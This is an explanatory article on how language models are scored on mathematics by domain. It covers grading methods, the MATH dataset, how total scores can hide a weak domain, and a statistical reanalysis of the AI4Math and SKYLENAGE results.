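# Per-domain evaluation of language models on mathematics

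## What is a per-domain mathematics score?

A per-domain mathematics score is the share of problems from one area of mathematics, such as geometry, that a language model gets right. Language models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Researchers test their mathematics with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with an agreed way of marking. Most published benchmark results give one number per model. Sorting the same results by area gives a separate score for each area, and these scores can differ considerably between two models with the same total.

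### From items to scores

A benchmark is made up of items, each consisting of one problem and its reference answer or marking scheme. A tester sends the problem to the model and marks the response.

Final-answer grading checks only whether the answer matches the reference. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, had models put the answer inside a box command so that a program could find it and compare it with the reference. The program ignores spaces and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, but no list of such rules is complete. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of −√2 + 1 and 1 − √2, which are equal but don't match in an exact string comparison. The research group Epoch AI wrote three graders, each more tolerant than the last,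 for its *MATH Level 5*, a test on the hardest MATH items. The first compares strings, the second uses algebra software to recognise that 5/2 equals 2.5, and the third uses a second language model to judge whether the two answers agree. Epoch's published plots normally use the third.

None of these markers checks the argument. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, their model was asked for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b) for positive numbers with a > b and ab = 8. It wrote a series of false inequalities and arrived at 8, which happens to be correct, so final-answer grading would give it full credit. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects to final-answer grading on the ground that mathematics has valued proof over assertion since Euclid.

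The alternative is proof grading, in which a judge reads the entire argument and marks it against a scheme, as at a mathematical olympiad, a competition in which school pupils write out full solutions. The usual scale runs from 0 to 7. In *RefGrader* (2025), a study of automated proof marking, 0 means no progress, 4 substantial progress, 5 one small flaw, 6 negligible issues and 7 a perfect proof. Calculating a percentage of correct proofs requires a cutoff on this scale, and *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) counts only a 7 as correct.

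People or language models can judge the proofs, though models are less reliable. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, judges saw the problem, an anonymised proof and, where one existed, a reference solution, and they could abstain if they lacked the expertise. The automatic grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gave 14 models average grades that correlated closely with those of human experts, at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Such graders do less well on single proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), humans had failed roughly one in seven of the proofs that passed under even the strictest marking rule. Errors of that kind can leave a ranking of models intact but may distort a score based on a handful of proofs from one area.

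If a benchmark has N items and a model gets C of them right, its aggregate score is C/N. A domain is an area of mathematics that the benchmark uses to group its items. If domain d has n items and the model gets c of them right, its domain score is c/n. The domain gap is the difference between one model's scores in two domains, or between its scores in one domain and the rest. A leaderboard, meaning a public ranking of models, normally uses the aggregate score, in which domains with more items count for more. People who build a diagnostic benchmark also want to find out where and how a model fails.

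### Five domains

Five domains appear often in this literature. The sample items below all come from a set of twenty that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to human volunteers.

- Algebra is the study of equations and of expressions with unknowns. Sample: add up all values of x for which |x − 1| = 7. The values are 8 and −6, so the answer is 2.
- Number theory is the study of whole numbers, and above all of divisibility and remainders. Sample: find the remainder when 1 + 2 + 2² + … + 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7. The sum equals 2¹⁰¹ − 1, and the answer is 3.
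- Geometry is the study of shapes, lengths, angles and positions. Sample: a triangle ABC has sides AC = 17, BC = 15 and AB = 8, and M is the midpoint of AB; how long is CM? The triangle has a right angle at B, so CM = √(15² + 4²) = √241.
- Combinatorics is the study of counting and arranging finite collections. Sample: in how many ways can a club of 25 fill three offices if one member may hold two of them but not all three? There are 25³ assignments, 25 of which break the rule, which leaves 15,600.
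- Probability is the study of how likely uncertain events are. Sample: four of the six seats in a train compartment are broken, and a passenger marks four seats on a form at random; what is the chance that he marks the right ones? There are 15 ways to choose four seats, so the answer is 1/15.

The train item shows how blurry the borders between areas are, since solving it is nearly all counting. Benchmarks draw these borders differently. MATH, the dataset of Hendrycks and colleagues, combines combinatorics and probability in one subject called Counting and Probability, so a model that is good at counting but bad at probability can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark for research-level mathematics, groups its 131 combinatorics items with algebra and number theory, and its 24 probability items with statistics in a small group. GPT-5-mini, a language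 model, assigned those labels. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring general machine intelligence, includes probability among its five mathematical areas but not combinatorics. Probability scores from different benchmarks are therefore not automatically comparable.

### Prompts and reasoning models

Scores also depend on the prompt, the text that the tester sends to the model. Zero-shot prompting gives the model the problem with no worked examples. Jahin, Bao and colleagues (2025) used it in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* to see what models can do without outside guidance. Few-shot prompting puts several solved problems before the new one.

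Chain-of-thought prompting instructs a model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering. One well-known version adds the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so writing down an intermediate result makes it available for the next step. A chain-of-thought prompt can also be zero-shot. Yoshida and colleagues call their set-up zero-shot because the prompt contains no examples, although it asks for step-by-step reasoning.

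In the first tests on MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when their largest GPT-2 model wrote a full solution before its answer. They suspected a snowball effect, in which an early mistake derails everything after it. They added that written solutions might become useful to models once their own earlier steps no longer led them into errors.

Developers train a reasoning model to produce long reasoning before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks for it. On 262 MATH problems, Jahin and colleagues measured 96.6% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and 67.6% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from the same company. Those two models differ in more than their reasoning, so comparing one model with and without extended reasoning isolates its effect better. On Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard, which uses 500 MATH problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet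 scored 91.6% with extended thinking on and 76.8% with it off.

### The MATH dataset and its first results

The MATH dataset is the best-known early example of per-subject reporting for language models. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, each with a worked solution. They sorted the problems into seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each problem also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The opening questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, while problems from the AIME, a much harder invitational exam, are level 5. Levels are relative to the subject, so a level 5 prealgebra problem is hard for prealgebra.

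The models of 2021 could process only text, so to test them on geometry, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the figures in Asymptote, a programming language for drawing. A triangle, for example, is given as commands that draw lines between pairs of coordinates, and the model has to infer from these what the figure looks like. Some geometry items therefore partly test the ability to read code.

The original results for five of the seven set-ups are below, in percent. B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Fine-tuning here means further training on MATH's own training problems, and the few-shot prompts contained eight problems with their answers. The item counts come from Yoshida and colleagues, and the precalculus count is the remainder of the 5,000 items.

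| Subject | Test items | GPT-2 0.1B, fine-tuned | GPT-2 1.5B, fine-tuned | GPT-3 13B, few-shot | GPT-3 13B, fine-tuned | GPT-3 175B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prealgebra | 871 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Algebra | 1,187 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Number theory | 540 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Counting and probability | 474 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Geometry | 479 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
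| Intermediate algebra | 903 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Precalculus | 546 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Average | 5,000 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Hendrycks and colleagues were mainly struck by how little model size helped. Fifteen times as many parameters raised the GPT-2 average by only 1.5 points. They calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They called this impractical and concluded that progress would probably require new algorithms, not just larger models. They also gave twenty of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

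With a few-shot prompt, geometry was GPT-3 13B's worst subject, at 1.0%, or about 5 correct answers out of 479. After fine-tuning, it was the model's best subject, at 7.1%, or about 34 correct answers. It seems more likely that the model learned what a MATH answer tends to look like than that a little extra training made it especially good at geometry. At scores this low, a few dozen lucky answers are enough to reorder the subjects.

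### How close MATH is to saturation

The forecast about scale, or at least the pessimism people could take from it, has not proved right. Leading models now answer nearly every MATH problem correctly, so the benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be near the highest level that seems attainable. The paper's saturation index runs from 0 to 1 and compares the spread of the top five scores with the statistical error of that spread. MATH-500, a 500-item subset of MATH, gets 0.92, in the band the paper labels very high. Its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%.

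The index is as high as 0.92 partly because of a cautious choice in its formula, which treats the 500 items as if there were about 22. Counting all 500 in the ordinary way would make the index far lower. But the one-point spread would still be below the usual 95% threshold for a real difference, about 1.4 points here, so the conclusion about the top models would not change.

Vals AI, an independent model-testing company, has stopped running its own 500-problem version on new releases for the same reason. Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads its final table, from January 2026, with 96.4%. Some models score rather differently in the two rankings. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has 98.3% in Akhtar and colleagues' data and 92.2% at Vals AI, a difference six times as large as the spread among the top five. When scores are this high, testing details such as the prompt, the choice of problems and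 the program that reads the answers can evidently matter more than the choice of model.

High totals on an old public benchmark may also reflect exposure to the test problems during training, a possibility Vals AI raises. Errors in the reference answers make scores near the maximum harder to interpret. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that such errors in popular benchmarks hide failures that models still have.

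Models below the very top still perform very differently across MATH subjects. Yoshida and colleagues examined the wrong answers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a mid-sized model that Meta released in 2024, excluding problems where it ran out of room before answering. They counted 41 errors among 1,187 algebra items and 124 among 479 geometry items, or about 3% against 26%. The second most common error across all subjects was misreading a figure, table or graph. Some of the geometry gap may therefore come from how the items are written, since this model, like those of 2021, received figures as text.

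Newer and harder benchmarks show gaps in much stronger models too. On the olympiad-level problems of *MathNet* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 79.4% in algebra and 56.3% in geometry. *AI4Math* (Peñaloza Perez, Lopez Orozco and colleagues, 2025) reported that geometry, combinatorics and probability remained hard for every model tested. These domain scores may show real weaknesses that the total hides, or they may mostly reflect which problems the builders chose and how they wrote them.

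## How can a total score hide a weak domain?

A total score is a weighted mean of the domain scores, and each domain's weight is its share of the items. A domain with a tenth of the items can therefore lower the total by at most ten percentage points, even if the model gets every item in it wrong.

### The weighted mean

Suppose that every item belongs to exactly one domain. The number of correct answers in a domain is its number of items times the domain score. Adding these products up and dividing by the total number of items gives

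S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where S is the aggregate score, k is the number of domains, s is a domain score and w is that domain's share of the items. The weights add up to 1.

On the MATH test set, the subjects' weights in the total score are 23.7% for algebra, 18.1% for intermediate algebra, 17.4% for prealgebra, 10.9% for precalculus, 10.8% for number theory, 9.6% for geometry, and 9.5% for counting and probability. The three algebra subjects make up 59% of the test. If a model's algebra score falls by ten points, its total falls by 2.4 points, while the same drop in geometry lowers the total by about one point.

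Suppose Model A scores 95% in five of the subjects but 50% in geometry and in counting and probability. Those two subjects have 953 of the 5,000 items, or 19.1%, so Model A's total is 0.809 × 95 + 0.191 × 50, which is 86.4%. A model that scores 86.4% in every subject gets the same total. A leaderboard would show the two models as tied, even though Model A fails half of all geometry problems and the other model fails about one in seven.

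Real profiles are usually less extreme, but the arithmetic is the same. Yoshida and colleagues counted 124 geometry errors for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is 21% of its 583 errors, though geometry made up less than 10% of the items. The model gets one geometry item in four wrong, but this raises its overall error rate by only 1.5 points, from 10.2% without geometry to 11.7%.

### Averaging over items or over domains

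One response is to average the domain scores, so that each domain counts equally. Model A then gets (5 × 95 + 2 × 50)/7, or 82.1%, while the even model stays at 86.4%. The item average estimates how often a model will solve a problem drawn at random from the whole benchmark, while the domain average estimates how often it will solve one drawn at random from a randomly chosen domain.

The "average" column that Hendrycks and colleagues published for MATH is an average over individual problems. GPT-3 175B with a few-shot prompt scores 5.2% in that column, but the average of its seven subject scores is 4.9%. The smallest GPT-2 scores 5.4% by both methods, so weighting subjects equally increases its lead over GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, from 0.2 to 0.5 points.

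Some benchmarks avoid the choice between the two averages by having domains of equal size. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) introduced OlymMATH, an olympiad-level benchmark. Its hard set has 25 problems each in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, so the two averages are identical. They can differ on the easy set, which has 33 geometry problems and only 13 in number theory.

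Equal weights also have problems. They depend on how the builders divided up mathematics. On MATH, algebra still gets three sevenths of the weight because it appears as three subjects. Equal weights also make each problem in a small domain count for more. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for university-level proofs, has an undergraduate set of 200 problems in eleven subjects, with 33 problems in probability and three in graph theory. One more correct proof would raise the domain average by 3 points if it were in graph theory, but by only 0.3 points if it were in probability. Either proof would raise the item average by 0.5 points.

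Even an equally weighted total can hide a weak domain. *A Definition of AGI* gives up to two points for each of five mathematical areas. GPT-4 gets 4 out of 10, with two points in arithmetic, one each in algebra and probability, and none in geometry or calculus. A model with one point in each of four areas would also get 4.

### How reweighting changes a ranking

Suppose Model B scores 85% in every subject. Its total is then 85% for any mix of subjects, which is below Model A's 86.4% on MATH. Model A's total, in percent, is 95 − 45w, where w is the combined share of its two weak subjects. The two models tie when w is 22.2%, and Model B scores higher when w is larger.

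Published benchmarks fall on both sides of that line. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains altered versions of 279 of the hardest MATH problems, with less geometry and more counting and probability than MATH itself. *AMO-Bench* (2025) has 50 competition problems, including 12 in combinatorics and 5 in geometry. The table below applies the fixed scores of Models A and B to each mix, counting graph theory and discrete mathematics as combinatorics.

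| Benchmark | Geometry, % of items | Combinatorics and probability, % of items | Model A total | Model B total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH test set | 9.6 | 9.5 | 86.4 | 85.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | 7.5 | 13.6 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| *AdvancedMathBench*, undergraduate | 6.5 | 22.5 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| *AMO-Bench* | 10.0 | 24.0 | 79.7 | 85.0 |
| OlymMATH, hard | 25.0 | 25.0 | 72.5 | 85.0 |
| *AdvancedMathBench*, qualifying exam | 26.7 | 31.1 | 69.0 | 85.0 |
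| OlymMATH, easy | 33.0 | 29.0 | 67.1 | 85.0 |

Model A's total score drops by 19 points from the first row to the last, even though its score in each subject stays the same. Real benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so a real model's subject scores would change too. This makes a drop between two benchmarks harder to explain, because harder problems and a different mix of subjects can both cause one. The mix can also vary within one benchmark. In *AdvancedMathBench*, geometry makes up 6.5% of the undergraduate set, while geometry and topology together make up 26.7% of the set based on qualifying exams.

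Reweighting can reverse real rankings too. In the 2021 MATH results, few-shot GPT-3 175B was slightly behind the smallest GPT-2 overall, but ahead of it in prealgebra, algebra, and counting and probability. Doubling only the number of prealgebra items would have put GPT-3 ahead overall, 5.6% to 5.4%, if both models had kept the same accuracy on them. Both scores are so low that this particular ranking matters little.

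### The SKYLENAGE results

Alibaba Group's *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) argues that a single total score hides distinct abilities, and gives results by subject for fifteen models of that year on two benchmarks. SKYLENAGE-MATH has 150 contest-style problems, from high-school to doctoral level. SKYLENAGE-ReasoningMATH has 100 problems that emphasise logic and spatial reasoning over routine calculation. Both use final-answer grading and cover the same seven subjects: algebra, calculus, combinatorics, geometry, graph theory, number theory and probability.

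A problem can have several subject labels and counts fully towards each. A model that fails a problem labelled both algebra and geometry loses credit in both subjects but only once in the total. The subject shares therefore add up to more than 1, and the weighted-mean formula holds only approximately.

On the 150 problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with 44.0%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 with 37.3% and Alibaba's own Qwen3-235B with 31.3%. The order changes by subject. GPT-5 led in combinatorics (58.3%) and graph theory (40.7%), and beat Qwen 40.0% to 28.0% in number theory. Grok had the best geometry score, 44.9%. The report recommends Qwen for probability, where it scored 42.9% despite trailing GPT-5 by almost 13 points overall.

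The totals on the 100 reasoning problems were much closer: 81% for GPT-5, 79% for Qwen and 75% for Grok. Some of the subject gaps look large. The last two columns of the table are inferred from the percentages. They give the smallest number of problems that could produce both scores and the implied gap in correct answers.

| Subject | GPT-5 | Rival | Smallest possible group | Gap in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
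| Number theory | 81.0% | Grok 4, 52.4% | 21 | 6 |
| Combinatorics | 92.9% | Grok 4, 71.4% | 14 | 3 |
| Probability | 83.3% | Grok 4, 50.0% | 6 | 2 |
| Geometry | 68.8% | Qwen3-235B, 75.0% | 16 | 1 |

The groups could be twice as large or more, but the set has only 100 problems, so they can't be very large. If there are 16 geometry problems, Qwen leads GPT-5 in geometry by a single problem. The report also compares GPT-5's 83.3% in probability with a score of 66.7%, which in a group of six is five correct answers against four. Confidence intervals for groups this small would be very wide.

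The 52.4% in number theory is Grok's and the lead over GPT-5 in geometry is Qwen's, so these figures don't describe a single model that is far behind GPT-5 in number theory and probability but ahead of it in geometry. According to the report, Qwen nearly matches GPT-5 in most subjects. The number theory result is therefore decent evidence that Grok and GPT-5 have different profiles, but the geometry result is only weak evidence that Qwen and GPT-5 do.

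### The per-subject oracle

The report proposes exploiting these differences with a "per-subject oracle", which picks the best model for each subject. For the 150-problem set, it suggests sending combinatorics, graph theory and number theory problems to GPT-5, geometry to Grok, and probability to Qwen. It predicts that this combination would beat any single model, by several percent on the reasoning set, but doesn't calculate a combined score.

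An oracle can't score lower than the best single model on the problems used to choose the models, at least where each problem has one subject. In every subject, it uses either that model or one with a higher score. This would be true even if all the models were equally good and their scores differed only by luck.

Luck has a much larger effect in small groups of problems. Imagine fifteen models that each have a 50% chance of solving any probability problem, independently of one another. With six problems, the best model will score 84% on average. An oracle that picks the best model would therefore appear to gain 34 points, even though all fifteen are equally good. With 60 problems, the best score would average about 61%. The apparent gain is smaller if the models tend to fail on the same problems, as real models may well do, but it disappears only if their results are identical.

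In the reasoning set, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved every graph theory problem but scored only 45% overall. The report suggests that the small number of problems may explain this, and advises caution with extreme scores in subjects that have few items. An oracle that follows the rule literally would still send all graph theory problems to Maverick, one of the weakest models tested.

A fairer test would choose the models on one half of the problems and score the combination on the other half. For the fifteen equal models, the expected score would return to 50%. The system would also have to identify the subject of each new problem itself, whereas the oracle uses the benchmark's own labels. Specialisation between models may well be worth exploiting, particularly where one model leads by several problems, but the gain is probably smaller than it appears from the subject tables.

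### When a total is enough

The total is the right score for someone whose problems match the benchmark's mix of topics and are similarly difficult. A tutoring service that receives questions in MATH's mix could expect Model A to answer 86.4% of them correctly. The service could ignore the model's weakness in geometry when predicting the number of complaints, but that weakness would matter to a pupil who asks only about geometry.

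A total is also enough to rank two models if one is at least as good as the other in every domain, because no weighting of the domains can then reverse their order. In the 2021 results, the largest GPT-2 beat few-shot GPT-3 13B in all seven MATH subjects, so it would have scored higher on any mix of them. The largest GPT-2 also had a higher total than the smallest, but it was slightly worse in number theory and intermediate algebra, so the smallest would have ranked first on a test of only those two subjects.

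Very high totals limit how weak a domain can be. A model that scores 99% on MATH makes 50 errors, and even if all of them were in geometry, it would still score 89.6% there. At 95%, it makes 250 errors, and its geometry score could be as low as 47.8%. Once the total falls to 90.4%, the model could have failed every geometry item. The limit is much weaker for small domains. On the undergraduate set of *AdvancedMathBench*, a model could score 98.5% without proving anything in graph theory.

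## Where does the claim about geometry, combinatorics and probability come from?

The claim that these three domains are hard for all models comes from AI4Math, a benchmark of 105 university-level problems on which Peñaloza Perez and colleagues tested six language models in May 2025. The three domains have the lowest average scores in the English results but not in the Spanish results for the same problems, though the row labels in the Spanish table are probably wrong. A later rerun by the same team supports the claim better for geometry and probability than for combinatorics.

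### How the team built AI4Math

Most mathematics benchmarks are in English, and Spanish ones are often translations. Translation can change a problem's meaning, so the team wanted problems originally written in Spanish. Six Latin American students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, wrote them at a two-day hackathon. According to the team's later article *Our experience running independent evaluations on LLMs*, the prizes cost about $1,750 and the computing about $290.

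Each problem had to be shorter than 120 words, have exactly one correct answer and be solvable without very long calculations. The author also had to supply a step-by-step solution. Nobody could submit more than three problems in one domain, so a domain with 15 problems needed at least five authors. Other participants then reviewed every problem in two rounds.

The final set has 16 problems in number theory, 14 in combinatorics, and 15 each in algebra, calculus, geometry, mathematical logic and probability. Because the domains are so close in size, averaging over problems gives nearly the same score as averaging over domains. One of the published probability problems is to find the chance that an icosahedron, a cube and a tetrahedron, rolled together as dice, do not add up to 2. The lowest possible total is 3, so the answer is 100%.

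The students also tried their problems on GPT-4o during the hackathon. They earned a point whenever it failed, and the hardest problems won awards. If GPT-4o solved a problem too easily, the organisers flagged it for revision or removal. This probably lowered GPT-4o's later scores. It may also have affected the comparison between domains, since a domain would look harder if the students were better at writing tricky problems for it.

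### Total scores in two languages

The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3. Each model received every problem in Spanish and in English, both with and without a request to explain the answer step by step. The team translated the problems into English with DeepL and checked the translations by hand.

Peñaloza Perez and colleagues graded all the responses themselves, judging each by its final answer. Each model had one attempt per problem and setting, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0.7 a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Responses could be at most 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

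The totals, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | English | Spanish | English, step by step | Spanish, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 69.5 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9 | 68.6 | 64.8 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 53.3 | 45.7 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 | 31.4 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 35.2 |

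According to the paper's abstract, the top three models scored above 70%, but DeepSeek-V3 never did. The average score across the six models ranged only from 53.5% to 55.9% over the four settings, so neither the language nor the step-by-step request made much difference overall.

GPT-4o is the exception, solving 56 problems in Spanish and 42 in English. This was the only language difference the team found to be statistically significant. With the step-by-step request, though, it did better in English, and its Spanish total fell to 39. That reversal suggests that chance may explain much of both differences.

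### The domain scores

The next table gives the six models' average score in each domain, in percent, when they received only the problem. The Spanish column lists the domain labels as printed in the paper.

| Domain | English | Spanish, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 33 | 64 |
| Combinatorics | 41 | 61 |
| Probability | 44 | 53 |
| Calculus | 59 | 38 |
| Mathematical logic | 63 | 49 |
| Number theory | 66 | 77 |
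| Algebra | 76 | 48 |

The English column fits the claim on average, but not for every model. Geometry's 33% is 30 correct answers out of 90. Geometry was apparently not especially hard for the best model, o3-mini, which got 12 out of 15 right (80%), slightly above its overall score of 77.1%. The other five models together got 18 out of 75 right (24%), so geometry was very hard for most of the models tested.

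In the team's own tests, the models also differed significantly in English geometry, as they did in number theory and algebra, but not in combinatorics or probability. With only 14 or 15 problems per domain, these tests can easily miss real differences. When the team compared domains within each model, the differences were significant for GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models, but not for o3-mini.

The Spanish column is much stranger. Taken at face value, it means that the models gained 31 points in geometry and lost 28 in algebra when the problems were in Spanish. These effects would also have to cancel almost exactly, since the average total changed by only 1.4 points. Calculus, algebra and logic would then be the hard domains in Spanish, and the claim would hold only for English.

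### McNemar's test

The paper contains enough information to check whether such large shifts happened. Peñaloza Perez and colleagues compared the two languages using McNemar's test, which is designed for two sets of yes-or-no results on the same items.

The test ignores problems that a model solved in both languages or in neither, because they don't favour either language. Let b be the number of problems that the model solved only in English, and c the number that it solved only in Spanish. If language makes no difference, each of these b + c problems is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss, and b and c should be similar. The test statistic is

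(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. A statistic above about 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

The paper doesn't give b and c, but they follow from the published figures. Their difference equals the difference between the two totals. DeepSeek-R1 solved 76 problems in English and 73 in Spanish, so b − c = 3 and the numerator is (3 − 1)² = 4. The published statistic is 0.8, so b + c must be 5. R1 therefore solved 4 problems only in English and 1 only in Spanish. For GPT-4o, the difference is 14 and the statistic is 7.04, so b + c = 24. GPT-4o solved 19 problems only in Spanish and 5 only in English.

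### Checking the domain scores against the test

The domain scores set a minimum for b + c. If a model solves ten geometry problems in English and seven in Spanish, at least three geometry problems must have different results in the two languages. The true number may be higher, because the model may have solved some problems only in Spanish. Adding up these differences over the seven domains gives the minimum for the whole benchmark.

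For DeepSeek-R1, the printed domain scores differ by 3, 3, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 6 problems, a total of 24, but McNemar's test implies that only 5 problems had different results. The two figures can't both be right. The same conflict appears for two other models. The last column of the table shows the minimum after two corrections (explained below) to the Spanish domain table.

| Model | Solved in English | Solved in Spanish | Differing problems implied by the test | Minimum from printed domain scores | Minimum after corrections |
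|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 73 | 5 | 24 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 56 | 24 | 32 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66 | 72 | 16 | 29 | 12 |

The error is more likely in the domain table than in the totals or the tests. The sum and difference of two whole numbers are always both even or both odd. The values implied by the totals and the tests pass this check for all three models, and also for Llama, where the difference is 7 and the sum is 27. Wrong totals would probably have produced fractions or impossible combinations somewhere.

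The most likely explanation is that the labels in the Spanish table were shifted by one row. The paper lists the domains in the order combinatorics, calculus, geometry, logic, probability, number theory, algebra. Each set of Spanish results seems to carry the label of the domain before its own. The geometry results appear under calculus, probability under logic, and number theory under probability. The combinatorics results, which should come first, appear under algebra, the last label.

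The number of problems in each row suggests the same mistake. AI4Math has 16 number theory problems and 14 combinatorics problems, but the Spanish results list 16 problems under probability and 14 under algebra. Moving the labels by one row matches both counts to the correct domains.

A second likely error is that the Spanish domain table swaps the columns for the two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3. The R1 column adds up to 72 correct answers and the V3 column to 73, but the table of totals gives 73 for R1 and 72 for V3. With both errors corrected, every minimum is below the number implied by McNemar's test, as it should be. For Llama, the corrected minimum is 9 and the implied number is 27.

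This is a reconstruction from published figures, and only the original answer sheets could confirm it. The team initially released the dataset only on request, to keep it out of future models' training data. The paper's public listing shows only one version, dated 25 May 2025, and no correction.

With the labels moved, the lowest Spanish averages are 38% in geometry, 48% in combinatorics and 49% in probability. The same three domains are lowest in English, so the claim doesn't depend on the language. Most of the differences between the two languages also shrink to seven points or less. The exception is number theory, where the average is 66% in English and 53% in Spanish.

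### The rerun

The team soon tested the same 105 problems again in *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025). They ran eight models three times in each of the four settings, dropping DeepSeek-R1 and adding Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. They also removed the 2,500-token limit because some of the newer models couldn't finish an answer within it.

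The rerun suggests that the original single attempts may have been unstable. Over three runs, GPT-4o and its smaller version were right in some runs and wrong in others on about 35% of the problems, and Grok-4 on about 10%. Of the twelve single-run rankings of the models (four settings with three runs each), ten ordered at least one pair of models differently from the ranking based on all three runs.

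The domain results were similar to those of the first study. The table compares them, in percent, with the original English and corrected Spanish scores.

| Domain | First study, English | First study, Spanish with labels moved | Rerun, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 33 | 38 | 29 |
| Probability | 44 | 49 | 30 |
| Combinatorics | 41 | 48 | 49 |
| Calculus | 59 | 61 | 55 |
| Number theory | 66 | 53 | 64 |
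| Mathematical logic | 63 | 64 | 80 |
| Algebra | 76 | 77 | 89 |

The percentages in the last column come from a statistical model that allows for some problems being harder than others. They estimate the chance of success on a typical problem in each domain. Such estimates tend to lie further from 50% than simple averages do, so the drop on probability problems from 44% or 49% to 30% doesn't mean that the models got worse at them.

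The order of the domains is easier to compare, and it supports the corrected labels. The corrected Spanish order matches the rerun's except for two swaps between neighbouring domains, combinatorics with probability and number theory with calculus. With the printed labels, geometry would be the second-easiest domain in Spanish, which would be hard to reconcile with its last place when the team combined both languages.

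Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues present the rerun as a match for the earlier findings, and geometry does score lowest and algebra highest. Combinatorics fits less well because its score of 49% is 19 points above probability and only 6 points below calculus, which the team does not call a persistent weakness. *Our experience running independent evaluations on LLMs* still repeats the claim for all three domains after the rerun.

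### How strong the rerun's evidence is

Three runs of 105 problems provide less information than one run of 315 different problems. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which develops tests for comparing models, warns that treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent makes p-values unreliable. If a model always gave the same answer to each problem, repeating the test would add no information.

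Some of the rerun's error margins have this flaw. Grok-4's best total was 79.7%, with a published 95% interval of 74.9% to 83.8%, which is the interval for 315 independent answers. For 105 independent answers, it would be about 71% to 86%, and the right width is probably somewhere between the two. The domain analysis is better because its statistical model accounts for which answers belong to the same problem.

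In its domain analysis, the paper reports that the domains differ in difficulty, with a test statistic of 13.5, six degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.005. But a statistic of 13.5 with six degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.036, so at least one of the published figures is wrong. If the statistic is right, the evidence that the domains differ at all is moderate, even though the team collected about 10,000 answers, because each domain has only about 15 problems and their difficulty varies a great deal.

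The rerun is also relevant to whether the same domains are hard for every model. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues compared two descriptions of their data. In one, a domain is harder or easier by the same amount for all models. In the other, each model has its own strengths and weaknesses. They chose the first and concluded that the order of the models is stable across domains.

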